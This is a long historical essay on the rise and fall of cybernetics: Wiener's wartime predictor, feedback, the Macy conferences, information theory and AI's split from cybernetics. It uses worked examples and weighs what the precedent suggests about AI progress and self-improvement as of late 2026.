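# The rise and fall of cybernetics as a precedent for AI and AI safety

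## What cybernetics was and how it became fashionable

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named it in 1947 and made it famous with a book the following year. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of one action and uses them to correct the next. A thermostat works by feedback, and so does a person reaching for a pencil. Wiener and his colleagues thought one theory could describe both. In the 1950s psychologists, anthropologists, engineers, management theorists and novelists took up cybernetics. By the 1970s it had lost most of its standing in the United States.

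Historians differ on why cybernetics fell. Cyberneticians may have promised too much, rival fields may have displaced them, or other disciplines may have absorbed the useful parts and dropped the name. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI), which has some of its roots in cybernetics, and for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

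### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services. He was soon working on anti-aircraft guns. The historian Peter Galison explained to Sina Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003) that a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's present position would miss. Aiming ahead of the plane in a straight line also failed if the pilot swerved. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow therefore tried to build a machine that could predict the plane's path, including its curves.

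A pilot under fire has less freedom than one might think, which gave them some hope. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, listed the constraints: too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the plane, the controls take time to change its course, and people under strain tend to fall back on their training. All this leaves regularities in the track. Wiener's method was to gather the statistics of the track so far and look for the rule that forecast best from them. Suppose f(t) is the plane's position at time t and the shell needs a seconds to arrive. The machine has to choose weights K(s) for the past positions f(t − s) so that the average of

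[f(t + a) − ∫ K(s) f(t − s) ds]²

is as small as possible. This is just the average squared error of the forecast. The best weights depend on how the plane flies, and there was a catch. The better an apparatus followed smooth curves, the more easily a small irregularity set it oscillating, so no single design could be best for every kind of path.

The predictor failed as a weapon. According to Galison, it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot were little help in predicting the next. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved paths, although the government found other uses for the mathematics. The officials who saw the machine were still impressed, because for those few seconds it seemed to anticipate what a person meant to do.

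The work also gave Wiener a way of describing people. Nobody on the ground could tell whether a wobble came from the pilot, the airframe or the wind, and they didn't need to know in order to hit the plane, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as one device. He then treated the gunner and gun, which had their own delays, the same way.

### Feedback, and how it goes wrong

Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people control their movements by feedback. Someone picking up a pencil decides only to pick it up, and the nervous system keeps reducing the distance between hand and pencil. The person does not choose which muscles to contract, and few people could name them. If this is right, the nervous system should be able to fail the way a ship's steering engine does, by overcorrecting.

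For example, suppose a room is 8 degrees off its target temperature, and at each step a controller measures the error and subtracts k times that error. The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one.

With k = 0.5, the error runs 8, 4, 2, 1. The controller corrects half the error each time, and the room approaches the target from one side. With k = 1.5, the error runs 8, −4, 2, −1. Every correction overshoots, so the room alternates between too warm and too cold, but the swings shrink and it still settles. With k = 2.5, the error runs 8, −12, 18, −27. Each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, so the swings grow. The boundary between settling and diverging is k = 2, where the error would alternate between 8 and −8 forever.

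In the last case, the controller has the right goal and an accurate thermometer, but it reacts too strongly. Delay makes this worse. If each reading arrives one step late, even the controller with k = 1.5, which settled before, produces 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29, and its swings keep growing. Wiener described the same behavior in steering engines. A correction that is too abrupt sends the rudder past its mark, the next sends it further past on the other side, and eventually the mechanism breaks down.

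Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether there was an illness in which a patient who tries to pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it together with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Wiener took this as a "most significant confirmation". It was a good sign, since he and Bigelow had predicted a symptom they hadn't heard of, but a resemblance between two kinds of oscillation isn't enough to show that the same mechanism produces both.

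### The 1943 paper

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their argument in January 1943 in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page paper with no equations. They proposed to study any object by what goes into it and what comes out, leaving aside its inner structure, and then to classify its behaviour by a series of divisions. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the paper "the first great paper on cybernetics" (quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*).

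They first separated active behaviour, where the object supplies its own energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, but a clock's is not, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback from the goal along the way. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't use feedback, because the strike is over before the snake could respond to what it sees. Behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba just follows a source, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

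Animals and machines appear on both sides of most of these divisions, as the classification was meant to show. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concluded that "a uniform behavioristic analysis is applicable to both machines and living organisms". It did not claim that the two are alike inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other large molecules, machines mostly of metal. A television receiver builds its picture with one detector that scans very fast, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. But the broad classes of behaviour, seen from outside, were the same. The paper also tried to rehabilitate the word "teleology", the explanation of things by their purposes, which had a bad name in science because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. If purpose just means correction by negative feedback, causes still come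 before their effects.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition let in nearly everything. As Galison recounted the dispute to Najafi, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a final condition, and so does a brick that falls on a passer-by, so both would count as purposeful. Wiener and a colleague replied that even a crooked roulette wheel could be called purposeful, but that it differs from a guided missile because the wheel is passive and the missile is active. This distinction separates missiles from bricks, but it doesn't settle the deeper disagreement over whether a purpose is anything more than a pattern an outsider can see. In 1942, Wiener could study an enemy pilot only from the outside. By 1950, Galison says, he was applying the same view to human intention in general, which is a much bigger claim than the gunnery problem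 could support.

Wiener and Rosenblueth tried to test the idea in the laboratory. In Mexico in 1946 they loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap made it contract rhythmically, then calculated the rhythm with the methods engineers used for oscillating control systems. The calculation gave 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between about 12 and 17, which Wiener called excellent agreement under the circumstances. He also said the result needed confirming before they published.

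### The Macy conferences

Wiener thought the sciences were wasting effort because they lacked a common language. Mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and physiologists were studying the same problems from different angles, each group with its own name for every idea, and some important work was done three or four times. A shared vocabulary would let each field use the others' results. He and his colleagues coined the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman because every existing term seemed biased towards one field or another.

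Wiener's favourite illustration involved Warren McCulloch, a brain researcher at the University of Illinois who was designing a device to let blind people read print by ear. The device had to recognise letters of any size. When the anatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw its diagram, he asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts then based a theory of vision on the resemblance.

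Such exchanges took place mainly at ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded between March 1946 and April 1953, nearly all in a New York hotel. McCulloch chaired them. Nobody published proceedings of the first five, so much of what historians know about those comes from letters and later interviews. *The Macy Conferences*, the American Society for Cybernetics' reconstruction of the record, lists 21 people in the original core group. Besides Wiener, Bigelow, Rosenblueth and Pitts, they included the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Claude Shannon, whose information theory deals with how much a channel can carry and how reliably, attended three of the later meetings as a guest.

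They argued about whether the brain is digital from the first meeting on. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts had described networks of idealised nerve cells that could carry out logical operations. These were forerunners of the neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. A nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much like a digit that is either 1 or 0, and on that view the brain resembles a digital computer. The physiologist Ralph Gerard thought the brain was closer to analog, working with continuous quantities, and he said so in 1946 and again at length in 1950. By then the argument had shifted from the brain to how to use the words. Everyone accepted that digital meant discrete and analog meant continuous, but they could not agree on which term applied to a given animal or machine. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider closed the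 discussion by saying "We will use the words as best we can," according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

That exchange suggests the common language was of limited help, and so do other disputes. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler came in 1947 to present his view that perception works through continuous fields in the brain, and McCulloch and Pitts dismissed it as theory without evidence. Kubie spoke repeatedly on neurosis, while Pitts complained that he could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis. In 1951 the participants argued over whether "information" has to include meaning. The group generally sided with those who wanted mechanisms over those who wanted to talk about experience, and some of the latter stopped coming.

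The geneticist Max Delbrück attended only one of the conferences, in 1948, and told an interviewer in the 1960s that it was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The discussion that day was largely about language, which may not have suited him. McCulloch also made modest claims for the work. In 1953 he cited strong arguments against the theory he and Pitts had proposed of how the brain recognises shapes. When he summed up what the ten conferences had agreed on, he wrote that the members had got to know one another better and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

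The meetings had some success, though less than a universal science would have needed. Steve Heims (1991) says in *The Cybernetics Group* that his history of the social scientists who attended held together only when he followed the conversations, rather than looking for each person's contribution to a discipline. Some participants also changed how they worked. The American Society for Cybernetics notes that Alex Bavelas, who studied small groups, gradually replaced the looser concepts of his early training with ones closer to information theory.

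### The craze

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, first from a Paris publisher and then in an American edition. It mixes autobiography and philosophy with pages of difficult mathematics, and nobody expected it to sell. The American edition went through at least five printings in its first year, according to History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing*. Karl Stephan, reviewing the historian Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, says it had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. American Heritage's *The Geeks Have a Word for It* calls it a book "that millions bought and dozens finished". That exaggerates the sales, but probably few buyers did finish it. Kline makes a similar point by comparing it to Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*.

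On 27 December 1948 *Time*, citing Wiener, reported that calculating machines, like brains, could go insane when circulating impulses got out of control. In 1950 Wiener published a shorter and easier book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. e-flux's *The Poetry of Feedback* lists it among the books on cybernetics that sold hundreds of thousands of copies. At the 1950 Macy meeting Gerard complained about inflated claims and undue publicity, partly because of articles like the one in *Time*. Robots became the popular emblem of cybernetics, but when the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the Macy discussions by topic, he found at most five about robots and 17 about logical machines as models of the brain and the computer.

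Novelists soon drew on cybernetics. Thomas Swann, citing Kline in *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, gives Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* as examples. Advertisers sold such novels alongside Wiener's own book. L. Ron Hubbard also borrowed from cybernetics for Dianetics, the self-help system he later developed into Scientology. Wiener had his lawyer demand that the Dianetics Foundation stop using his name and remove him from its list of associate members, but Shannon thought highly of Hubbard and put him in touch with McCulloch. Wiener later complained that the public had taken a serious contribution to science as "science fiction and as sensationalism".

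Stephan says that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were in great favour in the 1950s, and specialist journals appeared to publish the work. Mead and Bateson pressed Wiener to spend much of his time on social problems, but he declined because he doubted that the data were good enough. The political scientist Karl Deutsch nevertheless used the theory of communication to analyse government, with some encouragement from Wiener, who wrote to him that social systems and machines obeyed the "same grammar". The sociologist Talcott Parsons worked cybernetics into his general theory of society. In Britain, Stafford Beer made it into a theory of management. He later designed a management system for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, Project Cybersyn, which David Auerbach (2017) calls "truly bizarre" in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*.

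Soviet critics at first condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois science", but within a few years the authorities reversed themselves. Planners tried to apply it to the economy, and it rose, as Galison told Najafi, "almost to a state philosophy". Some American scientists were by then treating cybernetics as a fad, but fear of falling behind the Soviet Union led the Central Intelligence Agency to help set up the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. The society's founding therefore reflected the Cold War more than the state of the research. Wiener, who had refused military funding since the war, also died in 1964.

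### Kline's "cybernetics moment"

In *The cybernetics moment*, the main history of the subject, Kline (2015) argues that cybernetics and information theory did much to create the belief that we live in an "information age". Engineers had given "information" a precise mathematical meaning. Scientists in other fields borrowed the word, journalists used it to explain the new computers, and it came to mean whatever computers store and send. Cybernetics had helped to start this way of talking but was then displaced by it. By the 1980s little remained of cybernetics in everyday speech except the prefix "cyber".

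The "moment" in the title of Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* is the period when people saw cybernetics and information theory as universal sciences. According to the publisher's summary at Hive, the enthusiasm lasted about twenty years after 1950. Kline's narrative covers a slightly longer period, from the late 1940s into the 1970s. Moritz Ingwersen, reviewing the book for the BSLS, quotes him as ending the moment "when information was becoming the keyword of our time". No single event marks the end, and there were signs of trouble well before it. Stephan thinks that by the late 1960s it was clear that uniting the physical and social sciences was only a hope.

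Swann, reviewing Kline's book, points out that people were already using "information" to mean stored data in the late 1940s, so the popular meaning can't simply have replaced the technical one later. He also regrets that Kline's focus on the United States leaves only a passing mention of Beer, a leading figure in Europe. This focus affects how far the book can serve as a precedent, because Kline documents how scientists, funders and the press in one country gained and lost interest in a universal science. The dates would be different for the Soviet Union or Chile.

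Many people would now describe such a history as a hype cycle, a model of how expectations of a technology change over time, which the firm Gartner introduced in 1995. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) lists its stages as the innovation trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. American cybernetics fits the first three well enough. The last two are harder to apply, because feedback control and neural networks did become useful, but mostly to people who no longer called their work cybernetics.

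## The view that cybernetics promised too much

The simplest explanation of the fall is that cybernetics didn't do what its supporters promised. They offered one theory for cells, minds and societies. In engineering the theory gave numbers that people could check and use, but elsewhere it seldom did. By 1964, Stephan says, many people could see that scientists had overused the term. Many attempts to apply cybernetics had fallen short of their promise, especially in biology and sociology.

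The experiment on the cat's thigh muscle shows what success required. Wiener and Rosenblueth detached one muscle, fixed it to a lever, and worked from measurements of single nerve impulses passing through each part of the circuit. Even so, the engineers' equations came close to fitting only when they replaced the number of impulses with its logarithm. That gave them a prediction that the experiment could have contradicted. To make such a prediction about a society, cyberneticians would have had to specify the circuit, its parts and how fast signals pass through them, and they rarely did.

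### Wiener's doubts about social science

Wiener saw before most of his readers that cybernetics promised too much. In 1948 he agreed with Mead and Bateson that communication and feedback hold a society together and that social problems were urgent, but he distrusted the social data.

Wiener argued that statistics need long runs of data collected under roughly constant conditions, and that societies keep changing. He saw little use in combining figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, or figures on rubber from before and after the spread of the car. His anti-aircraft predictor had the same limit, since it could work only while the pilot kept flying the same way. An economist with a century of annual figures might find that only the last fifteen come from an economy like the present one, which is too few to fit more than a simple rule.

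Wiener also thought that social scientists disturb what they study. Astronomers do not affect the stars they observe, and physicists usually deal with so many atoms that disturbing a few makes no difference. But an anthropologist who lives in a village changes it, and a missionary who writes down a language may turn his own misunderstandings into its rules. "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market," Wiener wrote. He concluded that the social sciences could never be accurate to more than a few decimal places, and that historians would still have to tell much of the story in the ordinary way. He thought that friends who hoped for more had come to believe a science of society was possible because they believed it was necessary.

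The point about short runs is the stronger of the two. No method can lengthen a run of data that a new technology has cut short, but some ways of observing people, such as a census or tax records, barely disturb them. Later cyberneticians tried to deal with the observer by developing a "second-order" cybernetics that treats the observer as part of the system, but Stephan describes it as more qualitative than Wiener's version and confined to rather marginal fields.

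Wiener warned readers against a science of society, but in the same chapter he showed them how to talk as if they had one. He judged that small, closely knit communities have a good deal of homeostasis, the ability to keep steady by self-correction, and that the free market has none. He may have been right, but he gave no way to measure homeostasis in a village or a market, so nobody could check the comparison.

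### Outside engineering

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more general reason for the failure in an online notebook entry begun in the 1990s. He thinks people did a lot of good science under the name of cybernetics, but "it just doesn't seem to hold together". If cybernetics is the study of all abstract machines, it is the same as existing mathematics, such as the theory of computation. If it is the narrower study of communication and control, the problem is that animals, machines and societies do these things by quite different mechanisms. They share only very general features, such as a controller's need for a channel to get information through.

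In the earlier thermostat example, each error is (1 − k) times the last one, and the same rule could describe a reaching hand. Cybernetics supplies little beyond this rule. Predicting whether the room's temperature or the hand will settle also requires k and the delay, which come from heating engineering or physiology. For a government correcting unemployment, k may not even stay the same from one year to the next.

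In 2021 Shalizi called this assessment "a little harsh". He had come to think he was too optimistic in assuming that every field that could use such ideas had already learned them. A general science of feedback therefore still has some use, if only in teaching, but that doesn't resolve his objection that the mechanisms differ.

Anthropology had an unusually good chance to benefit from cybernetics, since Mead and Bateson attended every Macy conference and spoke often. Samuel Gerald Collins, in the History of Anthropology Review, says that cybernetics had nevertheless "fizzled out by the 1970s" in the discipline. Mead and Bateson often used their fieldwork to offer exceptions to other people's generalisations. When Kubie generalised about human psychology, Mead replied that some other cultures lacked the contrast he was describing, but he continued as before. In 1950 Licklider gave a technical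 paper on how much speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it. Mead turned the discussion to what counts as a translation, and others added their own stories.

A common language is not much use if its words change meaning as they spread, as even "feedback" did. Mead and Bateson complained in 1976 that Lewin had taken the word to mean telling a group afterwards what had happened in it, and that this meaning had reached international conferences.

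Collins also considers the opposite view, that the Macy conferences succeeded too well, because game theory, neural networks and information theory all have some of their origins among the participants. But these successes are in mathematics and engineering, so they are consistent with the overreach explanation. The social sciences kept much less of cybernetics. Rudolf Stichweh reports in *Automaten* that an international encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences published in 2001 has no article on Wiener or cybernetics in its 16,695 pages. It has one on cyborgs, and one on "sociocybernetics" that covers only second-order cybernetics. This is better evidence that cybernetics lost its standing as a named field than that its ideas lost their influence.

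### Information theory had the same problem and survived

Information theory also promised too much and survived, which suggests that overpromising alone doesn't sink a field. *TMI*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes a long article by Francis Bello published in *Fortune* in December 1953. Bello wrote that information theory bore some of the same marks of greatness as relativity and quantum theory. Shannon read a draft and asked for a "much more modest" opening, but Bello went on to suggest that progress in peacetime and security in wartime might depend more on information theory than on nuclear bombs and power plants. Scientists were enthusiastic too, with one paper proposing to use the theory to study birdsong, and mentioning the theory was often a quick way to get research money.

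The theory itself is much narrower. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wants to send the result down a wire. One binary digit is enough, say 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and this amount of information is called one bit. For any number of equally likely possibilities, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which carries 5 bits because 2⁵ = 32.

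Now suppose the coin is bent and lands heads with probability p. The average information in a toss is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a fair coin, p = 0.5 and H = 1. For a coin with two heads, p = 1 and H = 0, because the receiver already knows the answer. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, H is about 0.47.

It may seem odd to send 0.47 of a binary digit, but one can get closer to it by sending the tosses in pairs:

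| Two tosses | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 |
| Tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 |

The most common result gets the shortest code, and the receiver can always tell where one code ends and the next begins. The average length is 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29 digits for two tosses, or about 0.65 per toss. Coding longer groups of tosses can bring the average as close to 0.47 digits per toss as one likes. Shannon proved that no code that preserves every result can have a lower average.

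To get an answer this exact, Shannon left out what most people mean by information. A coin toss yields one bit whether it decides which team kicks off or whether to start a war. Warren Weaver pointed out in his introduction to the book version of the theory that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. He added that the engineering might still have some bearing on meaning. Thomas Sutherland, in *Information Theory and its Detractors*, blames Weaver more than Shannon for stretching the theory past its original purpose.

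In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in March 1956 with an editorial, "The Bandwagon". He warned that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words would not solve all their problems. He wrote that information theory was at its core a branch of mathematics, and that its results weren't necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful in those fields, but only through the slow work of testing hypotheses by experiment. He also asked his colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

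Soni and Goodman say the editorial had its intended effect, but their evidence is mainly colleagues' memories of Shannon's character and frustrations. A warning probably can't do much by itself, since the one Wiener published eight years earlier didn't save cybernetics. Shannon had the advantage of engineering results he could fall back on. Even if the study of birdsong came to nothing, the limit of 0.47 bits would still be true and telephone engineers would still need it.

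Information theory disappointed in some of the fields that had borrowed it. Auerbach, in Issues in Science and Technology, says it has had far less impact in biology, physiology and robotics than in computer science and signal processing. He thinks it outlasted cybernetics chiefly because it remained a technical framework. The engineer John Pierce, quoted in Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*, similarly said that the theory "is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it".

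One problem with this argument is that Wiener's cybernetics had a technical core too. His mathematics of prediction and filtering was exact, and engineers went on using it. But "cybernetics" had never meant just that mathematics. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took its subject to be "all possible machines", and the subtitle of Wiener's book included animals. When the wider programme disappointed people, engineers designing filters could drop the word and keep the mathematics. A technical core can therefore protect a field's results, but the field's name survives only if people use it mainly for that core.

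It is also only one comparison, and not a perfectly fair one. In 1953 Bello described information theory as almost unknown to the general public, whereas cybernetics had already produced a bestseller. Shannon also worked at Bell Laboratories, whose parent company could use the theory in its telephone business. Less publicity and a paying customer might have saved information theory even without "The Bandwagon". Still, a theory with results that didn't depend on hype could clearly survive it.

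### Lloyd's argument about intelligent machines

Seth Lloyd (2019), who works on quantum computers, applies the history of cybernetics to AI in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*. He praises the engineering that came out of Wiener's ideas, including the control methods behind the Saturn V moon rocket, but calls the broader applications, to subjects such as language, law and religion, "an almost unequivocal failure". In his account, people hyped cybernetics from the late 1940s to the early 1960s about as much as they hyped computers and communications before the dot-com crash of 2000–2001, and it gave society at large few if any useful developments.

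Wiener saw no insuperable difficulty in giving artificial limbs a sense of pressure and position, but Lloyd says that limbs with neural feedback were still at a very early stage seventy years later. The first AI researchers made similar mistakes. Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. Lloyd concludes from such mistakes that people should be somewhat skeptical of the "technological singularity", in which machines improve themselves beyond human abilities.

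He also argues more directly that exponential growth in computing power has to stop somewhere, that chips were already running into physical limits, and that more power doesn't automatically give better software. Above all, he argues, machines learn from many examples, often with human teachers, so education is "as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers". He thinks a machine that learns this way won't rapidly bootstrap itself to superhuman ability.

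The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Wiener's largest error was to underestimate computers. In 1948 he described a chess machine that would look two or three moves ahead and would almost certainly lose to a careful, proficient player. Within fifty years a computer beat the world champion. Lloyd reports this, and says that Wiener also failed to foresee the collapse in the price of computing. If experts overestimate artificial limbs and underestimate computers, we should be less sure of any forecast about machines, including the forecast that they won't get out of control.

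### The argument in late 2026

Some of Lloyd's claims are now easier to test. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is correct whoever deserves the credit, and people can check it without sharing anyone's enthusiasm for AI. Outside engineering, cybernetics produced very few results that could be checked in this way.

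The proof also shows a weakness in the comparison with teenagers. Training an AI model may be slow and need a great many examples, as Lloyd says, but a company has to do it only once and can then run thousands of copies, which nobody can do with a teenager who has finished school.

AI is useful in more ordinary research too. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will do as little for science as cybernetics did for sociology. However, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Lloyd had written that obstacles delay technologies in ways that are hard to foresee, and testing seems to be one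 such obstacle.

The evidence on machines improving themselves is more mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This is a very fast change toward the self-improvement that Lloyd thought the evidence pointed away from, but it isn't yet a runaway process. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI presumably speeds up some of the remaining work too, so the true figure could be higher, but people and experiments can still slow the work.

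None of this shows when AI will reach a particular level. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat highly skilled professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. A proof about fluids is some reason to expect an earlier date, but we can't infer from it how much earlier, because most occupations have no computer program that checks the answers.

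The cybernetics precedent also doesn't help investors judge what an AI company is worth. Lloyd's comparison with the dot-com boom is more useful for this purpose, because the internet kept growing after many of the companies built on it had failed. Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so the company may well grow enough to meet its commitments, but it could also have excellent models and still run out of money.

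## The view that cybernetics was displaced and absorbed

AI promised at least as much as cybernetics did, and it kept its name. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would soon do any human job failed, but the historian Thomas Haigh shows in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI kept growing through the 1970s while cybernetics shrank. One explanation for the decline of cybernetics is that AI displaced it by taking its students, money and part of its subject. Another is that several disciplines absorbed its useful parts and left little for a separate field to do. Each explanation fits some parts of cybernetics better than others.

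### The name "artificial intelligence"

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer project on how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. He called the subject "artificial intelligence" and later gave two accounts of why. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) he recalled collecting papers with Shannon for a book, to which Shannon wanted to give the modest title *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". This account did not mention cybernetics. But in another, quoted in Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that one reason for the name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

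The accounts are compatible, since McCarthy called the wish to avoid Wiener only one of his reasons. The new field also had a narrower idea of thinking. Some early writers had called every computer a thinking machine, because its switches did what nerve cells do. AI researchers dropped this view, as Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM. For Simon, a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. *Rebraiding cybernetics and AI* (2026) reports a similar view from Jill Fain Lehman, an organiser of a recent symposium on rejoining the two fields. In her account, AI singled out humans as the example that mattered among the self-organising systems that cybernetics studied.

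The Dartmouth workshop was in the summer of 1956. McCarthy remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500. About 20 people came, mostly for short visits that did not always overlap, and McCarthy said there was "no real joint work". The only people with results from actual programs were Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, and the team of Allen Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw. The team's Logic Theorist proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches.

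In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), Umpleby dates the split to this meeting. He says that people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write programs had little to do with each other afterwards. This probably overstates how sharp the break was. McCarthy says the participants mostly continued their earlier work, and several had ties to cybernetics. Shannon had been a guest at the Macy conferences, and Marvin Minsky had experimented with neural networks. *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018) describes a slower separation that became entrenched over the following decade.

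### Departments and students

By good luck or good judgement, AI researchers settled in computer science just as the discipline was being created. Minsky and McCarthy started what became MIT's AI laboratory in 1958, and McCarthy had moved to Stanford by 1962. Newell and Simon worked at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Stanford and Carnegie both set up computer science departments in 1965. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the 11 people who won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in its first decade.

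AI researchers also had generous patrons. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly gave AI more money than all other sponsors worldwide combined. Most of it went to MIT and Stanford, and ARPA required no formal competitive review. The first head of its computing office was Licklider, who had debated the words "digital" and "analog" at the Macy conferences on cybernetics. His part in funding AI's rise doesn't fit very well with a story of two hostile camps.

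Military money alone can't explain why AI did better, because cyberneticians had it too. The physicist and engineer Heinz von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois on 1 January 1958. Umpleby calls it the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s, and Air Force and Navy grants provided most of its funding. But it did almost no teaching in its first decade, according to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000). Students worked on research projects without a set course of study. Umpleby says universities started a few cybernetics programmes and usually closed them when the founders retired or died.

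AI departments, by contrast, trained people who could start more AI departments. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. I think this is the most convincing part of the displacement view, because it explains how a field could miss its targets for twenty years and still gain members.

### How neural networks lost their place

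Newell described the history of AI as a series of binary choices. AI researchers chose symbols over continuous quantities, problem-solving over recognition, psychology over neuroscience, and programs that perform over programs that learn. Nearly every choice went against neural networks. People who chose the other way mostly ended up in electrical engineering.

The best-known network of the time was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University introduced in 1957 and built with Navy money. In its simplest form it has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It fires if

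ux + vy > t

where u and v are the strengths of the connections and t is a threshold. The perceptron learns from examples by adjusting these numbers.

Suppose we want the perceptron to fire when exactly one input is 1. It has to fire for x alone, so u > t, and for y alone, so v > t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. But then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron also fires when both inputs are 1. Training can't fix this, because no values of u, v and t meet all the conditions.

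A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are on, and a final unit can fire when the first is active and the second is not. Rosenblatt's supporters knew that single layers were limited and expected larger networks to do better, but they had no good method for training them. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert set out the limits of the simple networks in a 1969 book, *Perceptrons*. *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (Alwis, 2023) reports that Minsky later said the book might have been "overkill".

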